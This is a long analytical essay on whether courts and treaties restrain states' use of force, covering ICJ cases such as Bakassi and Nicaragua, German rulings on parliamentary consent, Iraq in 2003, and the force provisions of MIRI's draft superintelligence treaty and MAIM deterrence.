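Libya also had reasons to obey that were unrelated to the merits of the case. Its earlier defeats had shown that the strip would be expensive to hold, and France had backed Chad. Libya had also been under UN sanctions since 1992 over the bombing of two airliners, and it was asking the same Court to protect it from American and British pressure over the bombings, which gave it a motive to respect the Court's judgment on the strip. These circumstances help to explain why Libya was willing to comply, but without the judgment it would not have been clear how far its troops had to withdraw.

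### Nigeria and the Bakassi Peninsula

Bakassi is a marshy peninsula of about 1,000 square kilometres on the coast between Nigeria and Cameroon, with rich fishing and probably oil nearby, according to Dawn. Nigerian troops entered it in December 1993, and Cameroon sued in March 1994.

Nigeria had never agreed to submit this dispute to the International Court of Justice, but it had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1965. Cameroon had done the same only a few weeks before suing. Nigeria objected that it had been taken by surprise, and the Court rejected the objection in 1998. In October 2002 the Court ruled that a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany, the colonial powers at the time, had placed Bakassi in Cameroon. *Land and Maritime Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria* required Nigeria to withdraw "expeditiously and without condition".

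Nigeria at first refused to accept the ruling in full, and its eventual withdrawal was slow and subject to several conditions. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan brought the two presidents together, and a joint commission worked through the border section by section. Near Lake Chad, Nigeria gave up 33 villages and Cameroon handed two of them back. An agreement signed in June 2006 at Greentree, near New York, set a timetable for Bakassi and let Nigeria keep a presence in 18 per cent of the territory for two more years. Issaka and Ngandu (2008), in *Pacific Settlement of Border Disputes*, report that France and Britain pressed to keep the process moving. The final handover came in August 2008. PBS (2008) reported that the organisers had moved the ceremony to a Nigerian city for fear of violence, which had killed about 50 people in a year.

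The case passes the test, but it took nearly fifteen years from when the troops went in. Nigeria was the stronger country, most of the inhabitants considered themselves Nigerian, and opponents challenged the handover in Nigerian courts, so a simple realist theory would not have predicted that Nigeria would leave.

Issaka and Ngandu report the view that the ruling alone would not have ended the dispute, and they give most of the credit to political leadership. Both governments helped fund the conference their account comes from, so the praise for the presidents deserves some scepticism. But the point about the ruling is surely right. After the judges decided who owned Bakassi, the governments still had to negotiate when and how Nigeria would leave, and that took almost six years.

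### The German parliament's right to decide

The German Constitutional Court rules on who in Germany may decide to use force, but not on whether Germany should use it.

The question became urgent after German reunification, when Helmut Kohl's government sent forces to help monitor an embargo in the Adriatic, support the UN in Somalia, and fly in NATO's AWACS radar planes over Bosnia. The opposition Social Democrats challenged the missions in court, as did the Free Democrats, who were part of Kohl's coalition. In July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court (1994) held that the constitution allowed such missions, but that the government needed the consent of a simple majority in parliament, the Bundestag, for each armed deployment, generally in advance. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the judgment as a victory for Kohl, and it mostly was, since he lost only the power to deploy armed forces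 without parliament's consent.

#### The flights over Turkey

A harder case for the rule arose shortly before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when NATO stationed AWACS planes in Turkey to watch for Iraqi attacks. About a third of the crew members were German. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government, which opposed the war, called the flights routine and did not ask the Bundestag to approve them. On 20 March the Free Democrats, by then in opposition, proposed a motion demanding a vote on the mission. The Bundestag's majority defeated it, declining to claim a right that belonged to parliament as a whole.

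The Free Democrats asked the court for an immediate order, and the court refused. In *On the Participation of German Soldiers in NATO's AWACS Operation in Turkey* (2003), the judges weighed the harm of each mistake. Wrongly refusing the order would deny parliament its say over one mission, while wrongly granting it would force the government to seek approval or withdraw its crews during an international crisis. The judges could not conclude that the harm to parliament was clearly greater, so the flights continued until 17 April.

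Five years later the same court ruled that the government should have asked for approval. Under the test in *Deployment of German soldiers in AWACS aircraft over Turkey required the approval* (2008), there must be tangible evidence that a mission may lead to the use of weapons, and involvement in fighting must be close at hand. A mere possibility of fighting is not enough. By March 2003 the war was generally expected, and the crews' involvement depended only on whether Iraq attacked Turkey.

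That is a standard, and applying it requires a forecast. Courts often defer to governments on forecasts about war, but the German judges allowed no such deference. They held that the question is open to full judicial review and that doubts should be resolved in parliament's favour. This was a considerable change. In the 1980s the same court had stressed the executive's precedence in foreign policy, as the Bundestag's *Parlamentsheer unter exekutivem Befehl* (2008) notes. The judges now decide whether a mission is armed, and if it is, parliament decides whether it goes ahead.

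The ruling came five years after the flights had ended, so only later missions can show whether the government complied. In December 2012 Germany sent Patriot missile batteries to Turkey to guard against attacks from Syria, a task much like that of the AWACS planes. This time the government asked the Bundestag first. The rule doesn't always favour parliament, however. In 2015 the court found that an evacuation from Libya had not needed a vote because nobody had expected the soldiers to become involved in fighting.

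This settled the dispute for future missions as well. It also placed a comparatively small burden on the government, which normally has a majority in the Bundestag and can expect to win the vote. The government could not avoid the court, because it could not withdraw its consent to the constitution.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in early 1984 the CIA had Nicaraguan harbours mined. Nicaragua prepared to sue. The United States had accepted the International Court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that disputes with Central American states were excluded with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case three days later, and the Court held the United States to the six months'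 notice.

The United States also argued that judges could not deal with a continuing armed conflict, the kind of argument Lauterpacht had rejected. When the Court disagreed, the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and ended its acceptance of the Court's general jurisdiction later that year.

The Court ruled in June 1986, a little over two years after Nicaragua filed its case. The United States claimed it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua had supplied arms to rebels. The Court held that a state may use force to defend another only if that other state has suffered an armed attack, has declared that it was attacked, and has asked for help. Supplying weapons to rebels may be unlawful, but it was not an armed attack, and El Salvador had not asked for help in time. The Court found that the United States had broken the rules against force and intervention, and ordered it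 to stop and pay compensation.

The United States neither stopped supporting the contras nor paid Nicaragua compensation. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had voted to give the contras 100 million dollars, and the aid went ahead. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The fighting wound down after a regional peace plan in 1987 and an election in 1990. Nicaragua's new government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the compensation claim in 1991.

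The case fails the third condition because a legal body ruled against what the United States wanted, but the United States did not comply. Domestic politics did more than the judges to restrain the American campaign, at least for a while. The mining had stopped after an outcry in Congress in the spring of 1984, and Congress cut off military aid to the contras later that year but restored it in 1986.

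### Kosovo in 1999

From 24 March to 10 June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorised this, and nobody had attacked a NATO member. Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, and the Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3. That vote did not authorise the bombing, although some governments treated it as a sign of approval.

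Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries in April 1999 over their bombing campaign. In June, the International Court of Justice said it was profoundly concerned about the use of force, but it refused to order a halt because it doubted that it had jurisdiction. It dismissed the remaining cases in December 2004 because Yugoslavia had not been a UN member in 1999 and so had no right to bring them. More than five years after Yugoslavia sued, no court had ruled on whether the bombing was lawful.

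The law was also contested. Belgium argued in court that states may use force to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but most of its allies avoided claiming a general right to do so, perhaps because other states might use it too. An independent commission set up by the Swedish government concluded in 2000 that the campaign had been illegal but legitimate. The commission could treat legality and legitimacy as separate questions because its opinion was not legally binding.

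American law did not settle the dispute either. In April 1999 the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the air war. Some members sued President Bill Clinton for fighting without authorisation, and an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed it. In Germany, by contrast, the government sought the Bundestag's approval to join the campaign, as the Constitutional Court's 1994 judgment required, and received it in October 1998.

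### Iraq and the question of who decides on a breach

Security Council Resolution 1441, which all 15 members supported in November 2002, gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. It said that false statements and a failure to cooperate would together be a further "material breach". Inspectors were to report any such failure, and the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The resolution recalled that the Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences". It did not specify who would decide that Iraq had lost this opportunity, or whether the Council had to take a second decision before anyone used force.

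The omission was deliberate. France and Russia wanted a second decision to be required, and the United States and Britain did not. The omission let both sides vote for the text while keeping their own readings of it. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, assured the Council that the text had no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", but he also said that it did not stop any state from acting to defend itself or to enforce earlier resolutions.

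The American and British legal case relied on those earlier resolutions. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region, and in 1991 it had set the terms of a ceasefire. The two governments argued that a serious breach of those terms by Iraq would revive the 1990 authorisation, so their case depended on who could declare such a breach.

#### The Attorney General's advice

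Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, changed his answer within two months:

- On 14 January 2003 he gave Prime Minister Tony Blair a draft which concluded that the authority would not revive without a further decision by the Council.
- He then spoke to Britain's ambassador at the UN and, on 10 February, to American government lawyers, who told him how the negotiations had gone. They stressed that the text required the Council to consider the situation but not to decide anything.
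- On 7 March he advised in writing that a second resolution would be the safest course, but that a "reasonable case" existed without one. He warned that a court might well disagree, and that the argument needed strong evidence of Iraq's non-compliance. He also noted the American view that any member state could judge the breach for itself, and said he knew of no other state that shared it.
- The head of the armed forces wanted a plain answer on whether the war was lawful. By 13 March, Goldsmith had concluded that the better view was that it was.

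His conclusion still depended on a finding that Iraq had committed further breaches. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that he believed it had, and Blair's office did so the next day. The invasion began on 20 March. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry reported in 2016 that it was unclear what evidence Blair had relied on, and called the way the government had reached its legal position "far from satisfactory".

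The condition for using force was a breach of a binding resolution, and a prime minister who wanted to go to war certified that the breach had occurred. Goldsmith's advice did constrain him somewhat. Goldsmith had ruled out arguments from self-defence and humanitarian need, and the military would not act without his opinion. A lawyer who answered to the Security Council instead of the British cabinet might have kept to Goldsmith's first draft.

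No court with authority over the 2003 invasion of Iraq ever ruled on whether it was lawful. The UK's Chilcot inquiry, which was not a court, declined to give an opinion on the question. A Dutch commission of inquiry did conclude that the UN resolutions gave no mandate for the invasion, but only in 2010, nearly seven years after it took place.

### Iran in 2025 and the attacks of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The Board's finding gave no state a right to use force. Both attackers claimed self-defence, and Israel said it faced an existential and imminent threat.

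The Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act before it is hit if an attack is imminent, but they disagree about how close the attack must be. In March 2025, before Israel and the United States struck Iran, the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If that was right, an Iranian nuclear attack was some way off. Israel replied that waiting for clearer evidence could have left it without a chance to act. It could also argue, from its long conflict with Iran and Iran's allies, that it was already under attack. The Security Council met but adopted nothing, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution against itself or Israel. Only the two governments that carried out the strikes therefore decided whether the legal condition was met.

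On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked targets in Venezuela, seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The American ambassador told the Security Council that this was a law enforcement operation. The UN Charter has no exception for enforcing one state's criminal law on another's territory, but the Council took no action. At the end of February, the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign against Iran, again without the Council's authorisation.

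### Comparing the cases

| Dispute | How the losing side had consented | Time from dispute to ruling | Pressure besides the ruling | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank | Agreed after the shooting | 4 months | The British fleet | Russia paid |
| Greece and Bulgaria | League membership, then a specific promise | 1 week for the order, 2 months for the penalty | Threat of blockade | Greece withdrew and paid |
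| Aouzou Strip | Special agreement after the wars | 21 years | Past defeats, isolation | Libya withdrew |
| Bakassi | General acceptance in 1965, then objected | Almost 9 years | France, Britain and UN mediation | Nigeria withdrew over 6 years |
| German AWACS flights | No choice under the constitution | 5 years | Opposition parties | Later governments asked parliament |
| Nicaragua | General acceptance in 1946, then objected | About 2 years after filing | None strong enough | The United States continued |
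| Kosovo, Iraq, Iran in 2025 | No court had jurisdiction | No ruling | Protest | Governments judged their own claims |

Prior consent made most of these rulings possible, but the Nicaragua case shows that it does not guarantee compliance. In the settled cases, Nigeria and Libya gave up valuable land and Russia and Greece accepted blame, but no government had to fear for its survival. No government in these cases left the decision to a judge when it thought its existence was threatened.

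Outside pressure is harder to separate from other factors because nearly all the international cases that law settled involved it, but two pairs of cases help. Greece in 1925 and Italy in 1923 each invaded a neighbour over a killing and faced the League, and only Greece, the weaker invader, had to pay. Nigeria and the United States had both accepted the International Court's general jurisdiction, objected when a weaker neighbour used it, and lost. Nigeria complied under pressure from stronger states, while the United States refused, having a veto and no stronger state to fear. Both pairs fit what realists would expect, but two pairs are not much evidence, and the remedies differed, since a judgment about a border is easier to carry out than one about a secret war.

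In 2004, the American law professors Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams offered an explanation of how rulings can work without enforcement. Suppose two states claim the same strip of land. If one insists and the other yields, the first scores 5 and the second scores 1. If both insist, they fight and both score 0. Each would rather yield than fight, but hopes the other will yield first. After a ruling for Chad, both governments expect Chad to insist. Libya then scores 1 by leaving and 0 by staying, so it leaves, even if it has no respect for the judges. If Libya were strong enough to score 2 from a fight, it would do better by staying, whatever the court ruled. Outside pressure can lower that score below 1, which is a plausible account of what happened to Nigeria.

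#### Before or after the shooting

The rulings mostly came after the fighting and decided who owned the land, who owed money and who had been to blame. In the Greek case, however, the Council stopped an operation that was under way. The International Court has tried to do the same and failed against great powers. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine sued, it voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia carried on. The order came early enough to matter, so slow procedure does not explain its failure.

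The German judgment of 1994 is the only one here that regularly affects decisions before any shots are fired. It requires parliament's agreement but leaves the decision itself open, so parliament can still approve a foolish war or refuse a necessary one. The rule is easier to follow than one that depends on whether a threat is imminent, because a government can obey it by holding a vote.

### The selection problem

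The high rate at which states obey international courts is misleading, because states choose which disputes to submit and tend to submit those they can accept losing. Downs and his colleagues made a similar complaint about the record of treaty compliance.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose there are 100 disputes, half over modest interests and half over vital ones, and losing governments would obey 90 per cent of rulings on modest interests and 20 per cent of rulings on vital ones. If governments submitted 40 of the modest disputes and only 5 of the vital ones, the losers would obey 36 modest rulings and 1 vital ruling, or 82 per cent of the total. If every dispute went to court, they would obey 55 per cent. In both cases, the relevant rate for a vital dispute would be 20 per cent.

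A selection effect could also partly explain a poor record in court. Governments settle many easy disputes themselves, so courts see the harder ones in which diplomacy has failed, as it had between Libya and Chad. But this applies mainly to disputes that both sides are willing to litigate, and they are seldom willing to litigate the largest disputes over force.

The best evidence comes from cases in which the losing government could not choose whether to go to court. Among disputes between states, Bakassi and Nicaragua come closest, because the losing government in each had accepted the court's jurisdiction decades earlier, without knowing what the dispute would be. One of the two complied with the ruling. In the German cases the government had almost no choice, because it cannot opt out of its own constitutional court, but these cases show little about how a state responds to an international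 court.

Even states that accept the International Court's jurisdiction in general tend to start choosing which disputes it can hear. The United States ended its acceptance after Nicaragua sued, and Nigeria narrowed its own in 1998, while the Bakassi case was still running. Thailand withdrew its forces from the temple of Preah Vihear after the Court awarded it to Cambodia in 1962, a success by the test used here. But when the two countries fought along the same border in 2025, Cambodia wanted to return to the Court and Thailand refused. Britain, which still accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, was sued in 2014 over its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and won on a preliminary point. In 2017 it changed its terms of acceptance to exclude any dispute about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent.

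## Who may use force under a proposed superintelligence treaty

Arms control treaties usually don't specify who may attack a government that breaks them. MIRI's researchers address this question in Article XII of their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

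### What Article XII allows

Under the draft, any party may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The actions must be "necessary and proportionate". They range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Several conditions apply:

- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies and other urgent cases, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
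- The party must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.
- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, either at the start or "as soon as security permits".
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or the acting party itself decides that the threat has abated.
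- The other parties may not retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.
- The Executive Council reviews every action.

The draft's compute limits partly determine when these powers apply. Unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as aiming at superintelligence, so a government trying to stop a run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP would not have to prove what the developers intended. It would still have to judge whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. Refusing to admit inspectors would break the treaty but would not by itself justify force, which requires evidence of activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence.

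MIRI's researchers considered leaving the threat of force implicit. They made it explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when governments know the consequences of a violation. This also let them include limits on misuse. They particularly want to deter governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them, since fear of the technology would not restrain them. In their commentary on disputes, they concede that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks its security requires. Article XII is therefore an attempt to regulate attacks that states might carry out anyway.

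### A strike on a country outside the treaty

Suppose the United States and China have joined the treaty and a third country has not. American intelligence concludes from satellite images and a defector's account that this country has put 5,000 H100 chips in one building and begun a forbidden training run. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

Washington would decide whether the evidence was credible. The draft does not require it to show the evidence to China or the Coalition Technical Body before acting. The Council can recommend a Protective Action, but a party can take one without its recommendation. The procedure that gives an accused government five days to explain itself applies only between parties. Washington could also skip sanctions, which take months to work, under an exception for urgent cases. A six-day run would qualify, as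 would most runs on a large cluster.

After the strike, Washington would have to publish its purpose and targets but not its evidence. If the chips turned out to have been running an existing model for the country's hospitals, the draft would offer no compensation, and it does not specify whether an honest mistake counts as a violation. Only parties can raise a dispute, so the country that lost its data centre would need a party such as France to complain on its behalf. The Council, which has the United States as one of its two members, would then review the strike. As in Iraq in 2003, a government that wanted to use force would have judged for itself whether the facts justified it.

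Only the United States and China govern the treaty at first, but any party may use force under it. Letting more governments act alone makes it more likely that a real superintelligence project will be stopped, but also that a harmless site will be attacked. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten governments can each act alone, and that each recognises a real project 80 per cent of the time but mistakes a harmless site for one 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one government will almost certainly recognise a real project, but the chance that at least one will attack a harmless site is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the United States and China both had to agree first, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 0.25 per cent, but they would stop only 64 per cent of real projects.

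Governments that share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. MIRI's researchers believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone, which is a reason to prefer the arrangement that misses the fewest projects. But a mistaken strike on a country with nuclear weapons could also be catastrophic.

MIRI hopes that such strikes would rarely be needed, because a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could deny chips to everyone else. MIRI offers Iran and North Korea as models for dealing with countries that refused to join. Neither is very encouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and years of sabotage did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to near weapons grade.

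### One Council member against the other

Suppose the United States suspects a Chinese data centre of violating the treaty. It raises the concern, and China denies the violation within five days. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, but the Council decides by consensus, so China is able to block it. The United States then destroys the building with missiles. It knows where to strike because the treaty required China to move its chips into declared facilities. The drafters consider this concentration an advantage because it makes the chips easier to disable.

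Suppose China calls a US strike an abuse and asks the Council to rule on it. The draft treaty requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. If a finding of abuse counts as proactive, the United States would have to agree to condemn itself. If it doesn't, the draft provides no voting rule for it. Majority voting would still require US agreement, because the Council has only two members. Excluding the United States from the vote would leave China as the only judge of its own complaint. A council of these two governments therefore can't make an impartial finding under any voting rule.

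The deadlock would also weaken the ban on retaliation, which protects only strikes that meet the article's requirements. Without a ruling from the Council, China would decide for itself whether the American strike had met them. It would presumably decide that the strike had not, and could then retaliate without admitting a breach. The draft sets no deadline for the review and no rules for what the two governments must do in the meantime. It also does not name the body that certifies that a threat has ended. If the Technical Body does this, the United States could veto the certificate and continue its attacks.

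*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same article on force but a different council. Five of the council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the other ten are elected, and most decisions need only a majority. If every member voted, eight could condemn an American strike over Washington's objection, then call for sanctions or even recommend Protective Actions against the United States. Other governments would still have to carry these out, but they would have a ruling to rely on. Washington and Beijing would probably find this version much harder to accept.

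Neither version excludes attacks on people. The examples of Protective Actions all concern AI projects and their equipment, but the list is open-ended. Prohibited research is one of the grounds for force, and a small team could do such research on ordinary computers. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, during a campaign that MIRI's researchers cite as a precedent.

### Self-defence under the UN Charter

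Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states. MIRI's draft relies on the exception for self-defence in Article 51 and adds that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

Some lawyers think a state may use force in self-defence only after an attack has begun. Others allow force against an imminent attack, and often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels when British forces destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a wider right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, but most governments have not accepted that claim.

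Webster's test concerns an imminent attack, whereas MIRI's draft requires only that the forbidden AI work be imminent. A training run is not an attack, and the finished model might never be used for one. The best legal argument for the draft is that imminence should depend partly on whether a state will have another chance to defend itself. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, listed this as one factor in 2012, in writing about terrorists. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, a state's last chance to defend itself would come before training finished.

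That argument is serious, but it rests on a forecast that experts dispute. A government could make a similar argument about almost any technology that might give its rival a permanent lead. The argument also fits accidents badly, because if a model escaped from its developers, the host state would have been reckless but would not have attacked anyone. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave dangers, but most lawyers think that plea cannot excuse an unlawful use of force.

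State practice is inconsistent. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested. MIRI's researchers cite the 2025 strikes on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. They are right that precedents show such measures are feasible, but these examples do little to show that the measures are lawful. The Security Council authorised neither the 2025 strikes nor Stuxnet, and its members disagreed about whether earlier resolutions covered the 1998 bombing.

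#### What parties and outsiders have agreed to

Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above other treaties, so governments cannot escape the Charter's ban on force by agreeing to call an attack protective. They could argue instead that they consented in advance to attacks on their own territory, as a government may invite foreign troops in. Lawyers dispute whether such consent still counts if the government objects when the attack happens.

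Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take action alone if they could not act together, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece, and its troops are still there. Lawyers never agreed whether "action" included force. MIRI's draft treaty is clearer about force and forbids permanent occupation, but it would still let the acting government decide when the threat had passed.

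The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them. The draft nevertheless refers to non-parties acting "in violation" of its articles, which they would have no duty to obey. The United States would have only the same right to use force against the third country with 5,000 chips as it had before the treaty. That country could claim self-defence and ask its allies for help, and those allies might not have promised to refrain from retaliation either.

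MIRI's researchers cite the 2006 UN sanctions on North Korea to show that a state can face action after leaving a treaty. But North Korea had to obey the sanctions resolution because the Security Council can bind every UN member. The Council could authorise force against an AI project in the same way. If the United States and China agreed, only Britain, France or Russia could veto the resolution. An AI treaty could require its members to seek the Council's authorisation before attacking a non-party. The draft treaty lists an appeal to the Council as only one of several possible steps.

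### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack one another's AI projects whatever a treaty allows, a prospect they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through superintelligence. It would first try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres. Expecting this, each government would hold back from seeking dominance, and no long negotiation would be needed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was able to sabotage them.

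The legal difficulty is at least as great as under MIRI's draft. The Charter forbids both force and the threat of it, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threats "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the government seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that a threat to stop it is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials come to understand the danger. That may happen, but a government that attacked today would have to justify the attack under the existing rules.

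#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat of attack gives a government little reason to stop, because it would lose its programme either way and an attack would leave it little worse off than stopping. If winning the race is worth 100 to a government, being attacked is worth −10 and stopping is worth 0, racing has the higher expected value unless the chance of an attack is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent.

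Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it defends the threat more as a way to slow a race than to prevent one.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, which depends on reliable retaliation and on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither, because a state would disrupt a project before it succeeded and could do so anonymously. That removes the objection about retaliation, but a government that does not know who sabotaged its data centre may blame the wrong country.

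Protecting data centres raises another problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their systems very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But companies also have to keep out criminals and spies, and much of the security that does this would also stop a foreign cyber command.

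#### Red lines and time to judge

Critics add that the proposal lacks a clear line that states must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this would take months to years. They also point out that deterrence can work with vague lines, since nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has tested that threshold.

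Vague lines are more dangerous in AI because companies have commercial reasons to keep approaching them. A rival would also have to distinguish full autonomy from heavy assistance from outside a foreign laboratory. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold similarly objects that states cannot see one another's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence. They are right, but poor visibility is also a reason for inspections.

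A treaty could supply those inspections and a compute limit that governments had agreed in advance. It could also increase the penalty for cheating. In the invented example, if collective sanctions raised the penalty for getting caught from 10 to 100, racing would stop being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passed 50 per cent, instead of 91 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They also say that the threat of sabotage could push states into agreeing to these more stable forms.

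A treaty might also give governments more time to decide whether to use force. MIRI's researchers accept that a violator could move quickly if countries kept their chips. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them. That would leave time for inspections, sanctions and a Security Council vote, but countries would also have to give up most of today's AI services.

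A smaller change would be to treat reversible measures differently from irreversible ones. A first response could be temporary, like the draft's 30-day emergency changes to compute limits. For example, the treaty could let a party cut off a suspected site's electricity for a week while independent experts examined the evidence. A missile strike can't be reversed, so the treaty could require approval before one. But if approval required the suspected government's consent, the other side would again have to choose between doing nothing and acting alone.
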